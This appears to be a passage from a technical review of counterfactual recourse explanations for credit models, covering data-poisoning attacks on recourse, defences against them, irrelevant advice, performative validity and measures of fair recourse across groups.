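The attack favours targets near the boundary because harm to one person spreads to similar people. If the search for recourse is exact and may change every feature, similar people need changes of similar size. So if poisoning increases the change one person needs by 6 units, the change needed by someone 1 unit away must increase by at least 4. In the first version of the paper, Artelt and colleagues prove a similar bound and conclude that an attacker can concentrate on a few well-chosen targets.

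The same bound makes it hard to harm women without also harming men with similar records. But it offers no protection if the model uses sex as an input and the search is not allowed to change that input, because a man and a woman with otherwise identical records can then face different decision boundaries.

Accurate counterfactual explanations help an attacker, because each one reveals an input that the model would approve. *The Dark Side of Explanations* uses counterfactuals in this way to design fake user profiles that poison a recommender system. The attack aims to change the system's recommendations rather than its explanations.

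### What the experiments found

Artelt and colleagues tested the attack on three data sets. German Credit describes 1,000 people, and they used only its seven numerical features. Communities and Crime has 1,994 records with 100 features each. Diabetes describes 442 patients, and the model predicts how far their disease will progress within a year.

They trained linear support vector machines, random forests and neural networks, and generated recourse with four methods. The simplest, "nearest", returns the closest training record that the model approves. Slack and colleagues also attacked the next two, DiCE and the prototype method. The fourth, FACE, searches for a path of realistic intermediate steps to an approved record. They measured the cost of recourse as the sum of the absolute changes.

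They tried doses of false records from 5% to 70%. For each search, they report the dose at which they saw a significant effect. The table shows the median rise in cost when the attack targeted everyone the model rejected.

| Search and dose | Data | Support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, 10% | Credit | 4.94 | 3.56 | 1.06 |
| | Diabetes | 2.28 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
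| | Crime | 9.81 | 4.32 | 5.18 |
| DiCE, 10% | Credit | 7.59 | 4.90 | 1.93 |
| | Diabetes | 2.23 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| | Crime | 9.45 | 6.85 | 6.65 |
| FACE, 40% | Credit | −0.91 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| | Diabetes | −0.03 | −0.24 | 1.60 |
| | Crime | 15.24 | 11.17 | 11.81 |
| Prototypes, 20% | Credit | 8.33 | 6.05 | 0.38 |
| | Diabetes | 2.46 | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| | Crime | 14.22 | 13.65 | 9.04 |

The cost rose in 33 of the 36 combinations. In the other three, all with FACE, it fell slightly despite a dose of 40%. The table leaves out the original costs, so it does not show whether a rise of 4.94 is a modest increase or a doubling. The rises are also hard to compare across data sets, because changes to 100 features tend to add up to more than changes to seven.

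Artelt and colleagues suggest that it may take more poisoned data to affect FACE and the prototype method because they look for realistic answers. The results for the nearest method weaken that explanation, because its answers are actual training records and 10% poisoning still made recourse harder in every test.

The subgroup attack placed false records only around members of one protected group, and its effect was measured by how much the recourse gap between groups grew. The groups were defined by sex in the Credit and Diabetes datasets and by race in the Crime dataset.

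| Search and dose | Data | Support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, 10% | Credit | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| | Diabetes | 1.23 | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| | Crime | 5.70 | 4.62 | 9.06 |
| DiCE, 40% | Credit | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| | Diabetes | 0.54 | 1.59 | 0.75 |
| | Crime | 7.51 | 6.96 | 10.09 |
| FACE, 40% | Credit | 0.73 | 3.18 | 0.22 |
| | Diabetes | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
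| | Crime | 0.46 | 14.32 | 1.86 |
| Prototypes, 50% | Credit | 9.79 | 0.07 | 9.11 |
| | Diabetes | 2.85 | 1.09 | 2.29 |
| | Crime | 12.40 | 1.27 | 0.47 |

The gap grew in 35 of 36 combinations, but six of the increases were below 0.2. The attack also needed four times as much poisoned data with DiCE and two and a half times as much with prototypes. Artelt and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the groups, which fits the bound on similar people. The recourse gap may also hide some of the effect because it doesn't show which group is worse off. If the targeted group started with the easier recourse, making its recourse harder would at first narrow the gap.

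They tested the local attack only with neural networks on the Diabetes data, because every rejected patient needed a separate poisoned training set. In this test too, the attack made recourse harder for the targeted patients. A journal version of the paper, published in 2026, adds a case study on explanations of events detected in water distribution networks.

### How small the doses are

The paper calls the amount of poison "relatively small", which is hard to accept for doses of 10% to 50%. Each model was trained on four-fifths of the data, or about 800 people in German Credit. A 10% dose adds at least 80 invented borrowers, and a 50% dose at least 400. At 50%, false records make up a third or more of the final training set.

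Other attacks on tabular models need much less poisoned data. *CatBack* (2025) plants a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the model give any record containing it the attacker's chosen label. It used doses of 1% to 10%, and at 1% the trigger usually worked more than 80% of the time. A trigger is easier to plant because the model only has to learn a pattern that real records rarely contain, while recourse poisoning has to outweigh the real records near the decision boundary. That may explain why recourse poisoning uses larger doses, which require the attacker to have far more access to the data.

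Adding many false records also makes the model less accurate. Artelt and colleagues found that performance fell as they added more, most of all in the global attack. A lender could notice this by testing each new model on old records it trusts. If the lender instead tests on part of the newly collected data, that part will include some of the false records, and a model that has learned from the other false records will look more accurate than it is.

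### Finding the false records

Artelt and colleagues ran two standard outlier detectors on the poisoned training sets. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags records that take only a few splits to isolate. Local Outlier Factor flags records whose surroundings are much emptier than those of their neighbours. The records they flagged were often false, but both detectors found a smaller share of the false records than random guessing did. Flagging a tenth of the data at random, for example, would find about a tenth of the false records.

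Outlier detectors fail here because the false records lie between those of real rejected people and real accepted people, so their features look ordinary. Only their labels are suspicious, and the detectors normally ignore labels.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposes a defence that looks for suspicious labels and corrects them. Recourse poisoning is hard for such a defence to detect because real people near the boundary often have different labels from their neighbours, and because the attack places several false records along the same line, where they make one another look normal. The 2026 version of the poisoning paper reports that existing defences failed to detect the false records.

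*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes another defence, Reject On Negative Impact, which removes training examples that make the model less accurate. This defence should be less effective against local and subgroup attacks, which reduce accuracy less than global ones do.

An auditor can also start with the harm and estimate which training examples contributed to it. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2024) train a neural network one example at a time and estimate the average cost of recourse after each step. They attribute each change in cost to the example the network has just learned from, then average these scores over many runs with the examples in a different order each time. Calculating a counterfactual for everyone at every step would take too long, so they use the difference between the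 network's scores for approval and refusal as a stand-in for cost. A second version looks for examples that widen the gap in cost between two groups.

The training examples that make recourse hardest are candidates for inspection or removal, but they may be genuine. A real record of a borrower with healthy finances who defaulted also pushes the decision boundary away from rejected applicants. A lender that deleted every such record would make recourse look easier by ignoring a real risk.

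Real records can build up where an attacker would put false ones. Applicants who follow counterfactual advice end up at or just beyond the boundary. If the lender approves them and they default, its next training set will contain real defaulters there. The boundary can move when many applicants follow their advice and the lender retrains the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* proves that advice can stop working as a result if it involves features that do not cause the outcome. An auditor who finds that recourse has become harder therefore cannot conclude that someone poisoned the data.

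### Steering the advice towards chosen features

Artelt and colleagues mention hiding attributes as another possible aim of poisoning, but they test only how poisoning affects the cost of recourse. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack that poisons training data to control which features a counterfactual recommends changing.

The closest work concerns other kinds of explanation. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) considers participants who train a shared model without pooling their data. A malicious participant submits false summaries of its explanations to change which features rank as most important, while keeping accuracy within acceptable limits. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* describes an older attack on spam filters that biased the training examples so that the filter learned particular weights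 and gave certain keywords less influence.

An attacker could steer the advice in the loan example by changing only the weights. The search recommends repaying debt because debt has the largest product of weight and MAD. The attacker could invent borrowers who stayed with their phone company for years and repaid their loans, and others who switched often and defaulted. If these records raised the phone weight from 0.05 to 0.08 and nothing else changed, the applicant could get the loan by staying with the phone company for 12.5 more months. Divided by the MAD, that change is 2.08, less than the 2.22 for repaying debt, so the search would recommend staying with the phone company instead.

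The false records could also change the MAD if the provider calculates it from the training data. But the MAD is a median, so changing it much would take many false records. If the months with a phone company follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of all the records would have to be false to raise the MAD from 6 months to 9, the point at which the advice changes.

With a more flexible model, an attacker could adapt the algorithm of Artelt and colleagues to find only the counterfactuals that reduce debt or increase savings, and add fake records of defaulters at those points in the training data. The model would learn to refuse people who reduced their debt or increased their savings, but still approve those who stayed with the phone company. An unmanipulated search for counterfactuals would then recommend staying with the phone company.

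Nobody appears to have tested any of these attacks on counterfactuals. Real features are correlated, so false records that weaken the effect of debt might also change the effect of savings. The attacker would also have to block every easier route to approval, including combinations of small changes, and might need even more poisoned data than the attacks that only make recourse harder.

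## How irrelevant recommendations leave real deficiencies in place

Advice to make an irrelevant change can leave problems uncorrected in both the applicant's finances and the model. A loan applicant who follows the advice may win approval while still carrying the debt that threatens repayment. The model's developers may also never find a bug or bias if the resulting letters to applicants sound sensible.

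Suppose the lender in the constructed loan example sets its cutoff where it expects 75% of borrowers to repay, and the refused applicant has a 60% chance of repaying. The lender earns 300 euros on a repaid loan and loses 700 euros on a default.

| Advice the applicant follows | Chance of repayment the lender expects | Real chance | Lender's average result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay about 3,333 euros of debt | 75% | 75% | 50 euros gained |
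| Stay 20 more months with the phone company | 75% | 60% | 100 euros lost |

Both changes raise the model's score equally, by 1.0 point. A lender with a stake in the phone company would have to earn more than 100 euros from it per applicant to cover the loss. An explanation provider that does not own the loans would not bear that loss, so it might send the same advice for a few euros.

### Acceptance and improvement

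*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the fact the model is meant to predict. In its example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and pass the screening while still infected.

Ordinary predictions can't measure improvement. People who have spent years with one phone company may repay more often because they lead settled lives, but staying with the company does not make anyone's life more settled. König and colleagues therefore define improvement by what would happen if a person actually carried out an action $a$, written $do(a)$:

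$$\gamma^{\text{ind}}(a)=P\bigl(Y^{\text{post}}=1\mid do(a),\,x^{\text{pre}}\bigr)$$

Here $x^{\text{pre}}$ is the person's record before the action, and $Y^{\text{post}}=1$ means the underlying fact is favourable afterwards. In the loan example, $\gamma$ is 0.75 for repaying the debt and 0.60 for staying with the phone company.

Calculating this number takes a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from its causes and from chance. Someone who knows only which features cause which can use a rougher version:

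$$\gamma^{\text{sub}}(a)=P\bigl(Y^{\text{post}}=1\mid do(a),\,x^{\text{pre}}_{G_a}\bigr)$$

$G_a$ contains the features that the action does not affect, so this is the average result for people who match the applicant on those features.

Their method recommends the cheapest action for which $\gamma$ reaches a chosen target. Only a cause of repayment can change repayment, so the method would never recommend the phone company. If the lender's predictions remain accurate after people act, the chance of acceptance is also at least

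$$\frac{\gamma-t}{1-t}$$

where $t$ is the model's cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, but a 75% chance guarantees only 50%.

König and colleagues compared this method with ordinary counterfactuals in four simulated settings, where they knew the true causes. The first figure in each cell is for counterfactuals and the second is for this method with a target of 95%. The refitted models learned from the same data as the original and were about as accurate.

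| Setting | Improved | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by a refitted model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | 41% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 99% | 3.08 / 4.08 |
| Two causes and one effect | 17% / 96% | 98% / 98% | 67% / 98% | 2.28 / 3.32 |
| Programming skill | 0% / 98% | 100% / 98% | 76% / 98% | 1.34 / 11.23 |
| Covid screening | 0% / 95% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 95% | 0.60 / 1.97 |

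In the programming setting, experience and a degree increase skill, and skill affects a person's record on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The counterfactuals recommended that applicants polish their GitHub profiles, and all of them were accepted without becoming better programmers.

The zero partly reflects how the researchers weighted the features. One more unit of experience counted as large a change as 50,000 more GitHub contributions, so any search for the smallest change would choose the contributions. The first row is a fairer warning because every feature there was a real cause, so nobody could game the model, yet only 41% of people improved. Counterfactual advice only takes people as far as the model's cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.5 leaves them with roughly even odds of improving.

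In König and colleagues' results, refitted models accepted 60% to 76% of people who followed counterfactual advice in three settings and everyone in the fourth. Their conclusion that other models are unlikely to accept such people is therefore too strong.

The stronger argument against irrelevant advice is that a lender that promises to honour it commits itself to approving people it should refuse. If the lender makes no promise, applicants may spend months on a change that doesn't get them approved. Advice that improves applicants avoids both problems, because any accurate model will then score them higher. But such advice takes more effort to follow, and the experiments assume correct causal knowledge, which lenders rarely have.

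### When many people follow the advice

In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) ask whether a classifier makes more mistakes once people act on its advice. They compare two extremes. In the compliant case, a person who changes their features becomes as likely to repay as others who already had those features, as when the applicant in the loan example repays the debt. In the defiant case, the person's chance of repaying does not change, as when the applicant stays with the phone company.

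Their main theorem concerns the most accurate classifier possible, with a cutoff at even odds and both kinds of mistake counting equally. Take a refused person with a chance $p$ of repaying, where $p$ is below one half. The classifier refuses them and is wrong with probability $p$. Recourse moves them to the boundary, where the classifier approves them. The probability of a mistake then rises by

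$$\tfrac12-p\;\;\text{(compliant)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-2p\;\;\text{(defiant)}$$

For someone with a 20% chance of repaying, the probability of a mistake rises from 20% to 50% in the compliant case and to 80% in the defiant case.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large groups of people whose features follow overlapping bell curves. Without recourse, the best classifier is wrong about 12% of the time. If everyone it rejects follows the recommended recourse, its error rate rises to about 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant case, where it approves everybody.

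Calling recourse harmful whenever it increases the classifier's mistakes is a poor way to measure what happens to applicants. In the compliant case, recourse raises a person's chance of repaying from 20% to 50%, which makes them harder to classify correctly. In the defiant case, the person's chance of repaying doesn't change, and the lender's extra mistakes are loans to people who were always likely to default.

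The increase in error also depends on the classifier being reasonably accurate to begin with. When the researchers fitted a straight boundary to data arranged in two nested circles, its error rate fell from 52% to 36% after recourse. With Wachter's search on census income data, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The researchers could not observe what these people would have earned after changing their features, so they assumed the compliant case and used another model to estimate it.

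A lender that expects people to follow its advice can raise its cutoff in advance. Suppose everyone up to 1.0 point short will stay with the phone company for as long as it takes to qualify. If the lender raises the cutoff by 1.0 point, the same people get loans as before it offered recourse. But those who used to clear the old cutoff by less than 1.0 point now have to stay with the phone company for up to 20 months first. Fokkema and colleagues prove that in the defiant case, this kind of adjustment leaves the lender's best achievable error rate unchanged, so recourse only adds work for applicants. If the advice is to repay debt, the same adjustment can reduce the lender's mistakes, because borrowers have to become safer before they get the loan.

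*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* examines whether advice still works after the lender retrains its model on data that include people who followed the advice. The researchers call advice performatively valid if the retrained model accepts everyone the original would have accepted, no matter how large a share of the new data comes from these people.

The phone company advice would probably fail this test. If many applicants stay for 20 more months and 40% of them default, the retrained model might give 0.03 points per month instead of 0.05. Twenty months would then close only 0.6 of the 1.0-point gap. Retraining improves the model, but an applicant who followed the advice and reapplies afterwards is refused again and still owes all of the original debt. By then, a provider that earned a commission from the phone company has already been paid.

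In König and colleagues' Covid example, the first model admitted everyone without symptoms, so the recommendation was to suppress them. After the researchers retrained the model on equal numbers of records from before and after people followed this advice, it refused everyone who was unvaccinated, even those without symptoms.

Advice about real causes can also fail if the model's decision relies on a feature that is only an effect. In an example from *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, an employer sees whether applicants have a degree and whether they are active on GitHub. A degree makes applicants more likely to be qualified, and so does autonomy, which the employer cannot see. The model accepts applicants who already have degrees, 55% of whom are qualified. It refuses people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have low or middling autonomy. If they all get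 degrees, only about 18% will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to about 43%. The retrained model then refuses everyone with a degree, including applicants the original model would have accepted.

The researchers prove that advice about causes stays valid if either the hidden influences change afresh between applications, as the weather does, or the applicant's features reveal as much about those influences after the applicant follows the advice as before. In their experiments, such advice kept its acceptance rate even in settings the proofs do not cover.

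Counterfactuals did much worse. One experiment used real data on college students to predict their first-year grades. When a third of the new training data came from people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80%. The researchers had again made effects easier to change than causes, so the result applies to cases where gaming is easy, and the experiment didn't measure how common those cases are.

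### What developers fail to see

Counterfactuals that give bad advice can still be very useful for finding faults in a model. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, trained a decision tree on German credit data and listed the counterfactuals for individual applicants. One refused applicant would have been accepted with more than 100 pounds in savings, but also with no savings account, or if the bank had not known whether the applicant had one.

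Suppose a provider sends only the part about having more than 100 pounds. The applicant receives reasonable advice, and a developer who reads the letter sees a model that rewards saving. The letter omits the part that would have alarmed the developer, that the model scores having no account above having a modest one. A well-meaning provider could produce the same letter by constraining the search so that savings can only increase.

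A developer who saw the full explanation might discover that the problem was in the data, not the model. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, warns that the widely used older version "suffers from severe errors in the coding information". The original German code list is in the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, and the University of Iowa hosts a copy of the older English labels. The table shows the savings categories side by side in order, with default rates calculated from the German list.

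| Position in the list | Savings in the German list | Savings in the older English labels | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or unknown | Under 100 marks | 36.0% |
| 2 | Under 100 marks | 100 to 500 marks | 33.0% |
| 3 | 100 to 500 marks | 500 to 1,000 marks | 17.5% |
| 4 | 500 to 1,000 marks | 1,000 marks or more | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 marks or more | None or unknown | 17.5% |

The English labels appear to be shifted by one place. If so, Sokol and Flach's tree refused this applicant for having no known savings and would have accepted them with any savings account, which is an unremarkable rule. The wrong labels would become a bug once a lender used them to enter new applicants, because the model would then treat people with no savings as if they had at least 1,000 marks. Checking accuracy on the old data would not reveal the mistake, since every record in it is mislabelled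 in the same way.

In another counterfactual, an applicant had asked for £836. The decision tree would have approved a loan of £663 or less, or one between £883 and £1,285. A letter that recommended borrowing less would hide that the tree would also approve a larger loan.

A third applicant, a woman, would have received a different decision as a man. The corrected release also casts doubt on this apparent direct evidence of discrimination. In the original data, single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a person's sex from that column. Experiments that use the older file to compare men with women may therefore be comparing mixed groups.

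Sokol and Flach also warn that applicants could exploit such explanations, for instance by closing a savings account. This risk gives a lender an honest reason to omit the savings anomaly from its letters, but not to withhold it from its own developers.

### Useless explanations without an adversary

Many explanations also fail to help even when nobody has manipulated them. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) studies the lists of important features that American lenders send to applicants they reject. Lenders commonly choose these features with SHAP or LIME, attribution methods that do not measure whether changing a feature would help the applicant.

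The responsiveness score does. For feature $j$, it is the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=\text{approved}\mid x'\in R_j(x)\bigr)$$

$R_j(x)$ contains every record the person could reach by changing feature $j$, with any resulting changes to other features included. In one of the paper's examples, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

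Cheon and colleagues computed these scores for three lending data sets and generated explanations that each named four features. The table shows their logistic regression results as shares of the people the model refused.

| Data | Could succeed by changing one feature | LIME named such a feature | SHAP named such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
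| Give Me Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% |

On the home equity data, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations listed no feature that could change the decision by itself. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because the model would refuse 22.2% of people whatever they did, and another 36.8% needed to change several features together. For people who could change the decision with one feature, SHAP listed such a feature about 55% of the time and LIME about 18%. Leaving out features that nobody can change raised the share of all SHAP explanations that listed such a feature only from 22.7% to 29.7%.

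Even a responsive feature can mislead someone who isn't told how to change it. On a more detailed version of the Give Me Credit data, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. Another, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%.

These figures give a baseline for useless explanations without manipulation, but they don't apply directly to counterfactuals. A valid counterfactual always changes the decision, so it can't fail in the way these lists do, but it can recommend a change that doesn't improve the applicant. The responsiveness score doesn't measure that. In the loan example, suppose the applicant could stay with the phone company for 1 to 60 more months. Of those 60 options, 41 would lead to approval, a score of 0.68, but none would make repayment more likely.

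Useless recommendations are weak evidence that a lender intentionally manipulated its explanations. On the home equity data, an honest lender using LIME would send useless lists to more than nine in ten people, so a dishonest lender could do little worse.

A better sign is a feature that appears too often and benefits the provider. Suppose the lender's declared method, run honestly, recommends the phone company to 10% of applicants, but 30 letters out of a random 100 recommend it. Chance would almost never produce that difference, but a bug or an undisclosed setting could. The comparison therefore shows that the lender departed from its declared method, but not why.

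### When an irrelevant feature belongs in the explanation

Whether a feature is relevant depends on what the explanation is for. If a bad model uses the number of months someone has been with a phone company, an accurate explanation of its decision may have to mention it.

König and colleagues accept this and distinguish explanations for contesting a decision, which have to reflect how the model works, including its mistakes, from recommendations for recourse, which have to reflect how the world works and can leave out much of the model. They imagine a person who is refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid. Getting vaccinated would lower this person's risk, but if that were the only advice they received, they would not learn that they had grounds for complaint. König and colleagues would also tell the person that the model would have predicted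 a lower risk for them if they came from another country.

Cheon and colleagues likewise note that American lenders' notices are meant to reveal discrimination and errors in people's records as well as to support recourse. Yet they suggest that lenders could withhold the explanation from applicants whom the model would refuse whatever they did, and alert developers or regulators instead. In one of their examples, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. Withholding the explanation in that case would hide the age rule from the people it affects.

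The separation has its own difficulty, because an applicant may have nothing to improve. Suppose another applicant has an 85% chance of repaying, well above the 75% the lender wants, and falls 1.0 point short of approval only because they recently changed phone companies. Advising this person to repay 3,333 euros of debt would make them spend money to make up for the lender's mistake. The irrelevant feature is the real reason for the refusal, so the lender should correct the model and approve the loan.

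## What manipulated recourse does to fairness

A lender can approve men and women at the same rate and still give rejected women worse advice. Researchers judge a lender's fairness by asking whether its decisions are fair, whether rejected people in each group have equally good ways to get approved, and whether its explanations would reveal any unfairness.

Fair decisions do not guarantee fair recourse. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a model that uses only income. In both groups, incomes centre on the cutoff, but one group's incomes are spread twice as widely. The model approves half of each group and makes no mistakes, so it passes the usual fairness tests. But the average rejected person is 0.80 units below the cutoff in one group and 1.60 in the other. Conversely, the average change needed for approval can be equal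 across groups even if the model rejects far more people from one of them.

Fairwashing makes an unfair model look fair, but Ferry and colleagues also report that explanations of a fair model can wrongly appear to rely on sensitive features. Different explanations for two groups don't prove manipulation either, because honest explanations would also differ if the model weighed features differently for each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, found that models with balanced outcomes can do this even for similar people. In their illustration, a model approves one applicant mainly for credit score and income, and a financially similar applicant from another group mainly for employment history and collateral.

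The manipulations affect decisions, recourse and audits differently.

| Manipulation | Model's decisions | Ways back to approval | What an auditor of the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting among valid counterfactuals | Unchanged | The same routes exist, but one group hears only about worse ones | Nothing unusual |
| Fairwashing with a surrogate | Unchanged | Unchanged | A model that looks fairer than the real one |
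| Training a model to mislead the search | Can change | Much easier for favoured people who receive the secret change | Similar costs for both groups |
| Poisoning the training data | Can change | Usually harder, sometimes mainly for one group | Harder recourse, but not its cause |

A manipulated model can be about as accurate as an ordinary one and still make different decisions. Two models that are each 81% accurate could disagree on up to 38% of people, because they might make their mistakes on different people.

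### Measures of fair recourse

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) instead use the true distance to the nearest record the model approves in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, because a poor search can distort the recourse gap. They compare the average distance among rejected people in each group. To make the averages more equal, they penalise the difference while training a support vector machine. Each new version of the model rejects different people, so they recalculate the averages and retrain until the decisions settle.

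On four data sets about credit and reoffending, this reduced the difference much more for people in the training data than for new people. With linear models, the difference fell by 52% to 90% on the training data but by only 0% to 29% on the test data. More flexible polynomial models did better, reducing it by 51% to 100% on the training data and 23% to 55% on the test data. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. A lender that measured fairness only on its training data would greatly overstate the improvement.

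Gupta and colleagues also considered equalising recourse by changing the advice instead of the model. They rejected the idea because some people would be told to make bigger changes than they needed to. A dishonest provider might not object to that, and could close the gap in the letters by giving men worse advice, without helping any women.

Their measure deliberately leaves out which changes a person is allowed or able to make. It also treats features as independent, although a raise, for example, usually increases savings too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore use a causal model to work out these side effects and count only the cost of the action itself. They compare average costs between groups, and also ask how much each person's cost would change if that person had belonged to another group:

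$$\Delta_{\text{ind}}=\max_{v,\,a}\;\bigl|\,r(v)-r(v_a)\,\bigr|$$

Here $r$ is the effort required by the easiest action that changes the decision, $v$ is a person's record, and $v_a$ is the record the causal model predicts that person would have had in group $a$.

Group averages can hide individual unfairness. In one example, the average distance is the same in both groups, but everyone would have received the opposite decision if they had been in the other group. Groups can also differ when there is no individual unfairness. In one simulation, a model with none had a difference of 0.90 between the groups' average costs, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary model.

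They also tested these measures on the Adult data, with a model that did not use sex, age or nationality. For 80 people with unfavourable predictions, they compared the cost of recourse with its predicted cost if the same person had belonged to each of the other groups. The average difference was 24.32. The largest, 61.53, was for an older woman from outside the United States who worked 25 hours a week. Her recourse was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. If she had been an older American man, her recourse would have been to get a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5.

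These numbers are a poor measure of effort. The cost of 67.0 is 92 minus 25, so one more hour of work a week counts as one unit, while a professional degree counts as between five and six. A more realistic scale might shrink the difference or reverse it. The causal measure also depends on assumptions about how sex, age and nationality affect the other features, and the data cannot fully confirm those assumptions.

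Recourse can become fairer without a change to the model. In the income example, equal recourse would require a model that approved everyone or nobody. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead consider a subsidy of 1.5 units for people in the group with more varied incomes who are more than 1.5 units below the cutoff. The difference between the groups' average distances to the cutoff would fall from 0.80 to about 0.12, and every decision would stay the same.

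More recent work counts how many people the advice helps. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, generate a shared list of up to five actions and apply three criteria:

- The share of people who can find at least one action on the list that works should be similar in both groups.
- The share whom the single most widely useful action would help should also be similar.
- Both groups should have the same number of effective actions, meaning actions that work for at least 60% of the group.

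The researchers call the first criterion individual fairness, but it compares groups. Two similar people could each find an action that works, but one could need much more effort to carry it out.

Giving groups the same number of options is not enough either. On an Alzheimer's disease data set, the version that aimed only for equal choice gave men and women the same number of effective actions, but about 39% of each group had no action that worked. Adding the first criterion raised the share of people with an action that worked from about 61% to about 85%.

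The results also depend on which features count as actionable. In the criminal justice data, Ezzeddine and colleagues treat a person's age at their latest arrest as actionable, although nobody can change it afterwards. In the Alzheimer's data, they do the same with scores from clinical assessments. Someone could practise for a memory test and get a better score without becoming any healthier, which would be an irrelevant change.

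None of these measures depends on which advice people actually receive, so a provider could score well on all of them and still recommend the useful actions to only one group.

### Equal distances, unequal chances

Suppose a lender receives 200 applications from each of two groups and rejects 100 from each. The provider advises some rejected applicants to repay 3,333 euros of debt, a change of 2.22 MADs. It tells the others that they would have got the loan if they had been 20 years younger, which is also a change of 2.22 MADs if the MAD of age is 9 years. Half the people who can act on their advice do so.

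| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at first | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Average distance in the letters | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Received actionable advice | 80 | 20 |
| Later approved | 40 | 10 |
| Approved in total | 140 (70%) | 110 (55%) |

The measured recourse gap is zero, but four times as many people in group A later get a loan as in the other group. Assigning impossible advice an infinite cost would not fix the measure, because both averages would then be infinite. An auditor should report the share of people with actionable advice separately from the average cost of that advice.

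The result assumes that people without usable advice never find another way to qualify. If 10% of them did, the totals would be 42 and 18, which is still a large difference.

Who is responsible for the difference depends on whether repaying debt would have changed the model's decisions. If it would not have worked for 80 people in group B, the model itself gives them worse recourse. If it would have worked for everyone, the provider created the difference through its choice of letters.

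Manipulated explanations do not make a model unfair, as the case where the provider is responsible shows. The provider's letters don't change the model, its approval rates, its error rates or the true distances to approval for the original 400 applicants, so a model that was fair by those measures is still fair by them.

The lending process is unfair, and the effects eventually show up in the model's decisions. Approval rates started out equal and ended up 15 percentage points apart because more people in group A learned what to change. An auditor who looked only at the later applications would find that group B had more debt, and might conclude that its members were worse at managing money.

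### What happens after retraining

The difference can keep growing even if the lender never retrains its model. If half of the remaining people with actionable advice follow it in a second round, later approvals rise to 60 in group A and 15 in group B. The difference grows from 30 to 45, but it cannot exceed 60, because only 80 people in group A and 20 in group B received actionable advice.

Retraining can remove that limit by affecting new applicants. As Popoola and Sheppard point out, lenders observe repayment only for people they approve, so the lender in this example learns more about group A than about group B.

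Suppose the two groups live in different districts and the lender assesses each district separately. It will relax its requirements for similar applicants if it is confident that at least 75% of them would repay. To be cautious, it subtracts two standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) from the repayment rate among the people who followed the advice.

| | Group A's district | Group B's district | Both together |
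|---|---|---|---|
| New borrowers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Repaid | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Repayment rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cautious estimate | 80.5% | 71.0% | 81.5% |

The two groups repay equally well, but the lender relaxes its requirements only for group A's district, because it has too little data on the other district. In the next round, it approves more people from group A at the outset, and so collects still more data on them.

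For the disparity to grow in this way, several things have to be true:

- The lender learns about repayment only from the people it approves.
- The model can distinguish the groups, directly or through a proxy such as district.
- The lender treats a lack of data as a risk.
- The people who follow the advice usually repay.
- The provider keeps sending better advice to group A.

If the lender assessed both districts together, it would relax its requirements for both. If group A had instead received easy but irrelevant advice, and only 24 of its 40 new borrowers had repaid, retraining would make the lender stricter with group A, and the disparity might shrink or reverse. Nobody appears to have tested this process with manipulated explanations, so we don't know how often it would occur.

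### Protected attributes as advice and as evidence

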